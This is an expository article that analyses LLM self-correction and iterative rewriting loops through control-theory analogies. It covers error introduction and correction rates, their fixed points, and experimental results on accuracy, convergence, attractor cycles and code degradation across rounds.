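
Engineers have several repairs, and the beacon shows how they differ:

- The first-estimates method keeps using the tangent from the first estimate, C = [1 0]. The bearing stays unobservable, but the approximation gets worse if the first estimate was poor.
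- Observability-constrained filters adjust the new tangent as little as possible so that it doesn't respond in the forbidden direction. Here, [0.995 0.100] becomes [0.995 0].
- Other filters change the coordinates. With distance and bearing in place of x and y, C is [1 0] at every estimate, and the problem disappears. Filters that describe the scene from the robot's own position, and the so-called invariant filters, use this idea.
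- Tian and colleagues leave the tangents alone and, after each correction, transform the filter's store of information so that its unobservable directions match the new estimate.

They tested their repair in 100 simulated runs along the recorded 228 m path of a handheld device. In the uncorrected filter, the squared orientation error averaged 13.55 times what the filter's own variance implied, where 1 is ideal. The repair brought this ratio to 0.916. It also cut the typical orientation error from 0.82 to 0.45 degrees, because false certainty in one direction distorts how the filter uses later measurements in others. On a simulated 9.2 km car journey, with the filter in its fullest configuration, the best version of the repair reduced the typical position error from 24.4 m to 14.0 m. The first-estimates method reduced it only to 21.8 m, and at higher noise levels sometimes did worse than no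 repair.

None of these repairs makes the heading observable, so it still drifts, but the filter now calculates a realistic uncertainty for it. A map with known positions can stop the drift, but careless processing can waste the map's information. *Map-based Visual-Inertial Localization* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) studied vehicles that match camera images to a map while estimating how their own coordinates line up with it. There too, the changing estimates introduced spurious information, and the estimator treated all four unobservable directions as observable. With first-estimates tangents and a separate correction for large accumulated errors, the paper's system had 45% less trajectory error than VINS-Fusion, an established program that failed to keep its error bounded on three of four datasets.

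A self-critique loop could make a similar error by rereading the same evidence from a slightly different draft each time and counting each reading as new. Whether language models do this has to be tested empirically, because they have no explicit matrix to inspect. The navigation case does show that growing confidence can be unwarranted even with good sensors and a plausible update rule.

### What closed-loop data cannot reveal

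Suppose an engineer wants to learn how a system responds to its input from records of the system under control. The system is

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

and the controller always applies u = −K·y. Substituting gives

y(t+1) = (a − b·K)·y(t) + noise

The records determine only the combination a − b·K. If K = 0.8 and the measured factor is 0.5, the true values might equally be a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, or a = 1.3 and b = 1, or a = 0.5 and b = 0. In the last case the controller has no effect, and the system settles on its own. More data will not help, because u is always an exact multiple of y, so no calculation can separate their effects.

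An outside test signal can. If the engineer adds a known random signal d to the input, so that u = −K·y + d, then

y(t+1) = (a − b·K)·y(t) + b·d(t) + noise

and the response to d gives b. A weak test signal needs patience. With noise of variance 1 and a test signal of variance 1, about 400 steps give b to within a typical error of 0.05. With a test signal of variance 0.01, the same precision takes 40,000 steps.

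Changing the controller also works. If K = 0.8 gives a factor of 0.5 and K = 0.4 gives 0.7, then b = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and a = 0.9.

The same ambiguity affects the log of a self-critique loop. Suppose the critic's severity score falls every round and the reviser always acts on the critique. A developer can't tell from the log whether the critiques caused the drop, because any request to rewrite might have had the same effect. The developer could find out by replacing some critiques, chosen at random, with a bare instruction to revise. Another test signal is a planted error, such as a changed number in a correct draft. Because the developer knows where the error is, whether the critic finds it is an outside measurement of the critic, although real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Neither test shows whether the score is biased unless someone also checks the resulting drafts against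 an answer key.

### Parameter drift and bursting

An adaptive controller estimates a and b while it runs and recalculates K from the latest estimates. When it succeeds in keeping the output near its target, the signals are small and the input follows the output almost exactly, so the data again determine only a − b·K. Noise then moves the estimates along the line of values that fit equally well, and nothing moves them back. In the simple error recursion, the error in that direction is multiplied by 1 at each step, so it accumulates.

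Suppose the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, so the system is unstable without control. The designer wants errors to halve at each step, which requires K = (a − 0.5)/b = 0.7. All estimates on the line â = 0.5 + 0.7·b̂ fit the data and give K = 0.7, so they can drift along this line for a long time without any change in the output. Even at b̂ = 0.02 and â = 0.514, the controller still halves errors at each step.

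At that point, however, a further error of only −0.02 in â changes K from 0.7 to −0.3. The true factor becomes 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, so the output grows by half at every step. Such sudden growth after a long calm is called a burst. The burst supplies the missing information. The data showed a − 0.7·b = 0.5 under the old gain and show a + 0.3·b = 1.5 under the new one, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. The estimates recover, the output settles, and the drift begins again.

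Brian Anderson analysed this pattern in 1985 and traced it to a lack of persistent excitation, meaning that the input varied too little, or in too few ways, to keep all the parameters identifiable. One remedy is a small, permanent test signal, which slightly worsens performance all the time. Designers can also stop the adaptation when the output error is no larger than the noise, keep the estimates within fixed limits, or pull them continually towards values measured beforehand.

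A loop that only revises text has no parameters to adapt, so bursting is a closer parallel for loops in which developers retrain the model on its own judgements. In a retraining loop, a long run of good scores could come from a model and critic that are drifting together. Bursts in a control system correct the estimates because a real sensor measures the failing output, but if the critic's judgements have shifted along with the model, a failure may never show up in the scores.

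## How accuracy changes over rounds of self-correction

When questions have known answers, an experimenter can mark the loop's responses before and after each round. The experimenter keeps these marks out of the loop and uses them to measure directly whether its error grows, shrinks or settles. A mathematical model with only two rates explains much of what researchers have found this way.

### Two rates and an end point

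The error introduction rate (EIR) is the probability that a round turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The error correction rate (ECR) is the probability that it turns a wrong answer into a correct one. If a share Acc(t) of the answers is correct after t rounds, a fraction 1 − EIR of those stay correct in the next round and a fraction ECR of the others become correct:

Acc(t+1) = Acc(t)·(1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc(t))·ECR

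Collecting the terms in Acc(t) gives

Acc(t+1) = ECR + λ·Acc(t), with λ = 1 − EIR − ECR

Accuracy stops changing when the answers lost in a round, Acc·EIR, equal the answers gained, (1 − Acc)·ECR. Solving for Acc gives the fixed point:

Acc* = ECR / (EIR + ECR)

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by λ, so

Acc(t) = Acc* + λᵗ·(Acc(0) − Acc*)

If a model starts at 90% accuracy and corrects 10% of its wrong answers per round, a small difference in its error introduction rate (EIR) determines whether the loop raises or lowers accuracy. EIR is the share of correct answers that the model makes wrong in each round.

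| | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIR 2% (λ = 0.88) | 90% | 89.2% | 86.9% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| EIR 0.5% (λ = 0.895) | 90% | 90.6% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 95.2% |

After one round, the accuracy of the two loops differs by less than 1.5 points, a gap that a test with a few hundred questions could easily miss. By the last round, the gap is nearly 12 points.

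The share of wrong answers, E = 1 − Acc, follows E(t+1) = λ·E(t) + EIR. This is the recursion for an uncorrected estimator, with λ in place of a and EIR in place of the bias b. As long as the model repairs some of its errors, λ is below 1 and E levels off at EIR/(EIR + ECR). A loop loses all its accuracy only if it introduces errors and never repairs any. With an EIR of 2% and an ECR of zero, accuracy falls from 90% to 33% after 50 rounds and continues toward zero.

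Individual answers keep changing after overall accuracy levels off. In the loop that settles at 83.3%, about 1.7% of all answers change from correct to incorrect in each round, and another 1.7% change from incorrect to correct. Whether a user gets a correct answer can therefore depend on the round in which the loop stops.

### What the experiments found

In 2023, Huang and colleagues had four models correct their own answers for up to two rounds, and accuracy fell on nearly every test. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost about a point on GSM8K, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. Many wrong options in CommonSenseQA look relevant to the question, and a prompt to find problems may push the model towards one of them.

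Huang and colleagues found that some of the gains reported in earlier papers depended on an answer key, which was used to stop the loop as soon as an answer was correct. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. In the two-state model, using the key sets EIR to zero, so accuracy approaches 100% for any positive ECR, even if the language model only guesses again each round. But the key is an outside measurement, and anyone who has it doesn't need the model's answer.

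Other gains came from feedback that made up for a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task from the Self-Refine paper, the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved that information into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

Accuracy before and after a single round does not reveal how often the model damages correct answers (EIR) or repairs wrong ones (ECR). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works through GPT-4's first round, in which the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. The model may have damaged 8 answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all 9 of its errors. If the rates were the same in both rounds, the second round's result makes it possible to estimate them. An EIR of 5.7% and an ECR of 32% reproduce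 both falls, with about 11 answers damaged and 3 repaired in the first round, and accuracy would eventually settle at 85%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on nine wrong answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured the rates directly for 11 models. They call 1 − EIR the "confidence level" (CL) and ECR the "critique score" (CS). The table shows five of their results on GSM8K, with the end point that accuracy would approach if the measured rates stayed constant.

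| Model | Before | After one round | EIR | ECR | Implied end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9% | 92.4% | 0.6% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 88.2% |

Over rounds of self-correction, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo move toward almost the same accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, improves, while GPT-4 Turbo gets worse even though it changes a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones.

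These experiments used a mild form of self-correction, in which the second prompt repeats the question without asking for a critique. That may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo gained accuracy here after losing it in 2023. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors, its ECR on GSM8K rose only from 44.9% to 47.9%, while its EIR rose from 8.3% to 22.3%, which lowered the implied end point from 84% to 68%. A prompt that encouraged confidence reduced both rates and left the end point at about 84%.

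The same researchers then tested whether one round predicts the next four. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the two-state recursion and used CL and CS from a single round to predict the accuracy curve. They compared it with the accuracy measured over five rounds, averaging five sampled answers per question. The measured curves followed the predictions closely, though the experiments covered only some of the 64 combinations of 8 models and 8 datasets.

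In a further test, the researchers gave Llama3-8B correct starting answers to a chosen share of the questions and wrong ones to the rest. After repeated self-correction, its accuracy ended up the same whether it had started at 0%, 100% or any of four levels in between. So the loop gradually loses the benefit of good initial answers, much as a room with a biased thermostat ends up at 18 degrees however warm it was at first.

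The end point that accuracy approaches depends on the model and the prompt. For Qwen-Max on GSM8K, earlier figures from Yang and colleagues (an EIR of 0.1% and an ECR of 11.5%) imply an end point of about 99%. The prompt "Are you sure?" lowered the end point of Llama3-8B so far that accuracy started above it and fell towards it. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". Their reasons are that accuracy can't rise above the end point and that the end points they found were not very high.

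Five rounds are too few to rule out a slow decline. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods, including one in which a model reconsiders its previous answer up to 64 times. On GSM8K, a small reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) rose from 71.1% to 90.5% after 8 rounds and was at 90.8% after 64. The larger QwQ-32B began at 94.8%, reached 95.3% after 8 rounds and was back at 94.8% after 64. Results varied more on smaller tests. On one set of competition problems, QwQ-32B rose from 85% to 87.5%, then fell to 75% after 32 rounds and was at 80% after 64. In these runs, error doesn't appear to grow without limit, at least for questions with short answers.

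Wang and colleagues also used the two-state model to predict where a third model would settle on five tests. The predictions were off by 2.88 points on average. They were off by 0.1 points or less on three tests, so the error on the other two must have averaged about 7 points.

### When another round pays

A round raises accuracy if it gains more answers than it loses, which means (1 − Acc)·ECR > Acc·EIR, or

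ECR / EIR > Acc / (1 − Acc)

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, recommend running another round only when this condition holds. The terms EIR and ECR come from their paper, which appeared in April 2026 under a different title, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* Reitich derived the same condition independently and points out that its right-hand side rises steeply with accuracy.

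| Accuracy before the round | Acc/(1 − Acc) | Highest EIR that breaks even, if ECR is 10% | Highest EIR that breaks even, if ECR is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.53% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.10% | 1.0% |

If a model is 99% accurate and corrects a tenth of its errors, self-correction lowers its accuracy when it makes more than about one in a thousand correct answers wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and predicts that it will matter most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. As models improve on a given test, self-correction therefore becomes harder to justify unless the rate at which it makes correct answers wrong (EIR) falls at least as fast as the share of wrong answers.

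Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH, and on the multi-step yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and OpenAI's o4-mini did not change. GPT-5 lost accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini lost 6.2 points. Every model that avoided a loss had an EIR below 0.5%.

That boundary varies with a model's starting accuracy and ECR. It is close to the break-even value in the table for a model at 95% accuracy with an ECR of 10%. Llama3-8B gained 7 points on GSM8K despite an EIR of 8.3%, because it started at 71% accuracy and corrected almost half of its errors.

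Liu and Meng also deliberately changed the EIR, which is better evidence of cause than comparing models. A "verify-first" prompt, which makes the model check its answer before revising it, cut GPT-4o-mini's EIR from 2% to 0% and turned its accuracy loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. An EIR of 2% can lower accuracy by at most 2 points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made little difference to models whose EIR was already below the boundary.

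Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points even though the loop no longer damaged correct answers, so GPT-4o-mini must have repaired hardly any of its wrong ones. The prompt mainly stopped it from changing its answers. Liu and Meng similarly conclude that prompts can prevent harm, but that real gains need a higher ECR, which probably has to come from training. They also tried adaptive self-consistency, which stops the loop early. It halted the harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

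They call their condition a "stability threshold" and describe EIR as a stability margin. In control engineering, a system is stable if deviations from its resting point shrink to zero. Here each round multiplies the deviation from the end point by λ, so the loop is stable whenever λ lies between −1 and 1, which is true of every pair of rates except both 0% or both 100%. The loop that falls from 90% to 83.3% is stable, and from a start of 60% it would climb to the same 83.3%. Raising its EIR to 50% would lower λ from 0.88 to 0.4, so it would settle faster, but at 16.7%. The condition shows only whether the present accuracy is below or above the end point, which a developer needs to know before running another round. It does not show whether the loop is stable.

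### Adding a controller

Wu and colleagues built CyberCorrect to improve both rates, using parts modelled on a control loop. The system leaves an answer alone unless the estimated severity of its errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it asks the model for a small edit at the faulty step, and above 0.7 it has the model rewrite everything from that step on. This is similar to a controller that responds more strongly to a larger error. The system also returns to the previous version after an apparent overshoot and limits the loop to three rounds.

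Wu and colleagues compare this rollback to windup protection, which stops integral action from building up a correction that the heater can't deliver. It is closer to a search procedure that rejects any step that worsens its score. The limit of three rounds guarantees that the loop ends, and the system does not use control theory to predict whether the loop will settle.

CyberCorrect was tested with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, most of them written by GPT-4 to contain one planted error. Accuracy was 58.4% without correction, 70.3% with Self-Refine, 73.6% with the best competing method and 79.8% with CyberCorrect. A majority vote over five separate answers, without revision, reached 67.5%. CyberCorrect repaired 78% of arithmetic errors but only 54% of false premises. Checking whether each step follows from the last can easily miss a false premise.

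The two-state model fits the results for different round limits well. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.4% with one round, 78.2% with two and 79.8% with three, so each gain was about a third of the one before. A fourth round lowered it slightly, to 79.6%.

The loop still made some correct answers wrong. Wu and colleagues report that it corrected 68.7% of the answers that were wrong at the start, which alone would have raised accuracy by 28.6 points. Since accuracy rose by only 21.4 points, the loop must have spoiled about one in eight of the initially correct answers, a loss of about 7 points. The rollback probably missed most of these errors because the model did not rate the revision as clearly worse than the original.

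When starting accuracy is 58%, the corrected answers easily outnumber the correct answers lost. If it were 95%, losing one correct answer in eight would lower accuracy by about 12 points, while fixing every error would raise it by only 5. Wu and colleagues also report gains on MATH and StrategyQA, but GPT-4 started low on those too, at 51.8% and 72.6%.

When parts of the system were removed one at a time, accuracy fell by 7.4 points without the error detector and by 5.6 without the repair instructions for specific types of error. The parts that stop the loop or undo changes mattered less. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points without the convergence test and by 2.7 without the rollback.

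### Do the rates stay constant?

Yang and colleagues checked this for Llama3-8B and found that CL and CS hardly changed from round to round. But the rates can't have been constant in one of Huang and colleagues' tests, where Llama-2's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 62.0% to 58.0% and then to 41.5%, a net loss of 8 correct answers in the first round and 33 in the second. With constant rates, each change in accuracy is λ times the previous one, so a fall can't speed up.

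Accuracy that rises and then falls is also hard to reconcile with constant rates, unless λ is negative. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports that the first round of correction brought most of the improvement for two Qwen3 models. When each new answer replaced the old one, the smaller model kept improving for three rounds, while the larger one peaked in the second. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), where a separate model sometimes acts as the critic, accuracy fell at some point between the first round and the fourth in 9 of 11 set-ups. Chance explains part of this. One set-up fell from 80% to 70% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but a year's set has only 30 problems, so the difference was three problems.

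*SanSi* (2026) provides a more precise test, using a model trained to refine its decision over eight loops without a written critique. Between the first and second loops, 15.3% of its answers went from wrong to right and 6.8% from right to wrong. Between the fourth and fifth, the figures were 1.9% and 1.7%. Because accuracy was rising, a constant EIR would have turned more right answers wrong in each loop, but the share that went from right to wrong fell by three quarters. This model's accuracy levels off because its answers stop changing, whereas in the two-state model gains and losses continue but cancel out. A prompted critic may behave differently, but a developer can tell the two cases apart by counting how many answers still change after accuracy levels off.

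### Questions of unequal difficulty

Even if the rates are constant for each question, their averages over all questions may change from round to round. Suppose that on half of a test, the model starts at 50% accuracy, corrects half of its remaining errors in each round and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. On the other half, it starts at 100%, changes 5% of its remaining correct answers to wrong ones in each round and never corrects an error. A developer who measures the first round over the whole test finds that the model made 3.3% of correct answers wrong (EIR) and corrected 50% of errors (ECR), and predicts that accuracy will settle at 93.75%.

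| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the first round | 75% | 85% | 91.8% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.75% |
| Actual | 75% | 85% | 89.7% | 87.9% | 79.9% | 67.9% | 50% |

At first, the quick repairs hide the slow damage. A developer who stopped after three rounds would see accuracy seem to level off just below 90%. Starting the loop from different accuracies, as Yang and colleagues did, would not reveal the problem if the errors can be repaired at all. Each kind of question would then reach its own final accuracy regardless of where it started, so the average would not depend on the start either. The example is extreme, and the 64-round runs show no such collapse, but it shows how a good five-round fit can still mislead.

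Reitich measured the effect on generated arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. One model solved each problem after reading another model's worked solution. When the test problems had the same mix of levels as the problems used to estimate the rates, one overall pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points. The average error rose to 7.1 points when all the test problems came from a single level, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points. On GSM8K, which has no difficulty labels, features such as question length separated the problems only weakly.

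Wang and colleagues tried to predict the rates for each question separately, but the estimates were too unstable, so they went back to an average for each dataset. They got useful results from estimating the model's chance of answering each question correctly at the first attempt, and their system skips self-correction when that chance is above the end point. On GSM8K, with a limit of eight rounds, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 93.3% accuracy with this system, compared with 88.4% when it reconsidered every answer. The system also scores answers with a separately trained verifier, so it doesn't rely only on the model's assessment of its own answers.

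Difficulty also helps explain why strong models may correct a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) found that a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger one 16.7%. Li suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are harder. The ECR can also fall within a single loop, because early rounds fix the easy errors and leave mostly hard ones.

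### Does the past matter?

The two-state model also assumes that the outcome of a round depends only on whether the current answer is correct. Yang and colleagues, like Liu and Meng, gave the language model only the question and its latest answer, without its earlier attempts. Self-Refine keeps the whole history in the prompt, which alone could make its transition rates change with every round.

Leaving out the history does not fully justify the assumption that only the current answer's correctness matters, because wrong answers can range from a slip in the last line of a sound solution to a misreading of the question. Reitich tested how much this matters in a chain of two steps. A second model's worked solution first influenced an answer, and a third model then checked and corrected the result. If only correctness matters, multiplying the rates of the two steps should give the rates for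 the whole chain. Within each sample of 600 problems, the calculated and measured probabilities differed by 2 to 6 percentage points on average, and by up to 13 points for particular types of problem. The chain used three different models, though, and a single model that checks its own work might depend more on the past.

If an answer is still wrong after several rounds of self-critique, the critic probably can't detect the error, so the answer is less likely to be corrected in the next round than the first-round ECR suggests. Before trusting the calculated end point of a long loop, a developer should therefore measure both rates again on answers that have already been through several rounds.

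## What repeated rewriting settles into

Most texts that a model revises have no answer key, so nobody can count the right and wrong versions. But comparing each version with the next shows whether a loop with no outside measurement is still changing the text or has settled.

### Telling settling from wandering

Researchers often measure change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text gives a scale from 0, for identical texts, to 1.

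Measuring drift requires comparing each version with the starting text as well as with the previous version, because small changes can add up or cancel out. A loop that changes 1% of a text every round will replace half of it in 50 rounds if each change falls in a new place, but will stay within 1% of the original if every second round undoes the one before. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes both comparisons. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026) compares each version with all the earlier ones to catch cycles. If the third version is identical to the first, comparing only consecutive versions shows two changes and misses the return.

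| What the text does | Change per round | Distance from the start | Distance from two rounds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at a fixed point | Falls to zero | Levels off | Falls to zero |
| Enters a two-step cycle | Stays above zero | Alternates between two values | Falls to zero |
| Wanders at random | Stays above zero | Grows, but ever more slowly | Stays above zero |
| Drifts in one direction | Stays above zero, though it may be small | Grows steadily | About twice the change per round |

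### Ten rounds on scientific abstracts

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the abstracts of 50 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. In each of ten rounds, the model received the paper's title, the current abstract and an instruction to improve the writing without changing any claim or number. It judged and revised the abstract in a single call, with explicit reasoning switched off. The researchers counted an abstract as approximately settled once two rounds in a row each had an edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%.

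All 50 abstracts settled by this test. At temperature 0, where the model chooses the most probable next word, they settled after 1.38 rounds on average, and all reached an exact fixed point after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, which allows more random choices, they settled after 2.42 rounds on average, and 94% came back unchanged at least once, after an average of 4.66 rounds.

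Abstracts that reached an exact fixed point did not always stay there. At temperature 0, 8% of the abstracts changed in the last round, although all of them had come back unchanged in an earlier round. A fully deterministic procedure would have kept returning the same text, so some randomness must have remained. At the default temperature, 44% changed in the last round.

For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average change, with t = 0 for the first revision:

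Δ_t ≈ 0.0585·e^(−0.923·t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% per round and adds up to about 0.097 over all rounds, so this part of the process moves the text by roughly a tenth at most. The second term is a constant floor of 0.7% per round. Those remaining changes would rewrite most of the abstract over 100 more rounds if they all went in the same direction, but would leave it essentially unchanged if they only added and removed the same hyphen. Wu and colleagues describe the late edits as punctuation, hyphenation and minor phrasing, which suggests that they don't accumulate, but ten rounds are too few to be sure. The close fit (R² = 0.990) is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can easily follow ten averages that fall smoothly.

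The prompt encouraged settling by instructing the model to keep any sentence that was "already optimal" and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. A smaller test on 15 ICML 2020 abstracts, written before such models were in common use, gave similar results. The first edits were somewhat larger (0.076 compared with 0.059), and the abstracts reached exact fixed points after 3.0 rounds.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the settled abstracts were better by having Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, compare the original, the first revision and the tenth for 10 of the 50 papers. It rated the tenth version best every time. The average clarity score rose from 4.0 out of 5 for the original to 4.7 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth, and the score for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0. Gemini found no loss of technical meaning in any version. These results are encouraging, but ten abstracts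 is a small sample, and no expert in the papers' subjects checked them. Gemini may also favor the same style of prose as GPT-5.5, in which case its ratings are not strictly an outside measurement.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

A prompt that demands a change leaves little room for a fixed point, so the loop often falls into a cycle instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each round starting from the last paraphrase. They scored periodicity as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. The score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, but the distances between all pairs of versions show two alternating groups of similar versions,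 the odd-numbered and the even-numbered.

When the model also received the previous version and had to differ from both that and the current one, the cycle grew to three steps. The model apparently returned to the nearest familiar wording that the instruction still allowed. Self-Refine keeps the whole history in the prompt, so it might lengthen some cycles instead of ending them, though nobody has tested this in the paraphrasing experiments.

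Neither switching randomly among four prompts nor alternating among four models broke the cycles. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the text became nonsense. The pattern also appeared when the models polished paragraphs, clarified them, or translated them back and forth.

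The models assigned higher probabilities to their own paraphrases with each round, although they had received no new information. Llama3-8B also assigned higher probabilities each round to paraphrases written by other models. A second model may therefore approve a much-revised text because both models assign high probabilities to the same wording.

Geng and colleagues found similar cycles when the model always chose the most probable next word. Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and back. With random sampling, in a test with 450 sentences and 500 rounds each, GPT-4o-mini was still producing new sentences after round 450 in about 70% of the chains. But it also kept returning to some earlier sentences. In the first half of a typical chain, about ten sentences appeared at least five times each. Geng and colleagues conclude that the chains had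 not reached a steady state even after 500 rounds.

Whole paragraphs rarely came back word for word, even though individual sentences did. Variants of a paragraph's sentences can combine in many ways, so a test for exact repetition will miss much of the cycling in a long document.

### Where the model pulls the text

A chain can move a long way before it settles, and the direction depends on the model's habits. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human texts through 50 rounds of rewriting by older models such as GPT-3.5. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line to the results:

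final value = I + s·(initial value)

If the slope s is 0, every chain ends at the same value. If s is between 0 and 1, the starting text still matters, and texts move towards an attractor, I/(1 − s), the value that rewriting would leave unchanged. For example, if I is 9 and s is 0.25 for reading difficulty, the attractor is 12. A text that starts at 20 ends at 14, and one that starts at 8 ends at 11.

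Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors when the instruction gave the model more freedom, such as when it had to continue a text instead of rephrasing it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length. After many rounds, the distributions of these properties often differed significantly from those after one round, so a bias too small to notice in a single revision can matter in a loop.

Repeatedly rewritten programs also settle into a few forms, even with no attempt to improve them. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to mutate short programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain ran for 300 steps, and every valid result was accepted. They counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's control structure but ignore details such as left or right. Of 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 87% visited fewer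 than 20 skeletons. A conventional program that replaced random parts of the code visited about 143 skeletons per chain, so the small programming language does not explain the repetition.

The wording of the prompt had a large, unpredictable effect. Asking for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7 skeletons in 300 steps, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. Results also varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 producing only one skeleton in some runs and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning producing up to 225. Gurkan and colleagues ran just one chain for each combination of model and prompt in this comparison, but the range is wide enough to show that convergence is not a fixed property of language models.

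### Code that settles while errors accumulate

Tests let researchers compare a program's stability with its correctness. Peitek and colleagues had GPT-5.1 revise 230 Java files for readability over five rounds, at temperature 0. The first round left 45% of the lines unchanged, the second 76% and the fifth 92%. When the prompt asked for better names, however, the model kept renaming things in about a fifth of the lines, often switching between similar names.

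The researchers then ran existing unit tests, which the model had never seen, on the 154 files that had usable ones. The pass rate fell slightly with each round, by less than one percentage point, even while the text was settling. Most failures concerned edge cases such as empty input, and later rounds occasionally repaired them. With the general prompt, the model also cut comments inside the code from an average of 1.3 per file to 0.2. If a deleted comment explained an odd-looking line, the model has no source from which to restore that explanation in a later round.

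Peitek and colleagues also started from versions of the code with meaningless names or no comments, and they interpret the results as convergence on a shared idea of readable code. The evidence is mixed. Over the five rounds, the similarity of changed lines between the original and the version without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87, while the similarity for the other two pairs rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87.

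Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, reported much greater damage from blind bug-fixing. They took 20 programming-contest problems and 40 submitted C++ programs for each, some correct and some not. In every round, they gave the model only the current program and told it that the program might or might not contain bugs. The model had no test results, earlier versions or problem statement, so the loop lacked a clear target as well as an outside measurement. The researchers used hidden tests, 23 per problem on average, to determine which versions were correct.

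The model either rewrote the whole file or wrote a patch that replaced one passage to fix the most important bug. The table gives the rates at temperature 0, averaged over all rounds of each run. A program that was correct at the start also counts towards the ECR once the model breaks it.

| Model | Edit format | Correct at the start: ECR | Correct at the start: EIR | Incorrect at the start: ECR | Incorrect at the start: EIR |
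|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Patch | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Patch | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Qwen with patches did worst. In runs that began with correct programs, it repaired 4.1% of incorrect versions per round and broke 42.4% of correct ones. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at about 9% according to the fixed-point formula. The rates were even worse in runs that began with incorrect programs, but the EIR of 44.0% is uncertain, with a standard error of 9.9 points, because the model produced few correct versions to break.

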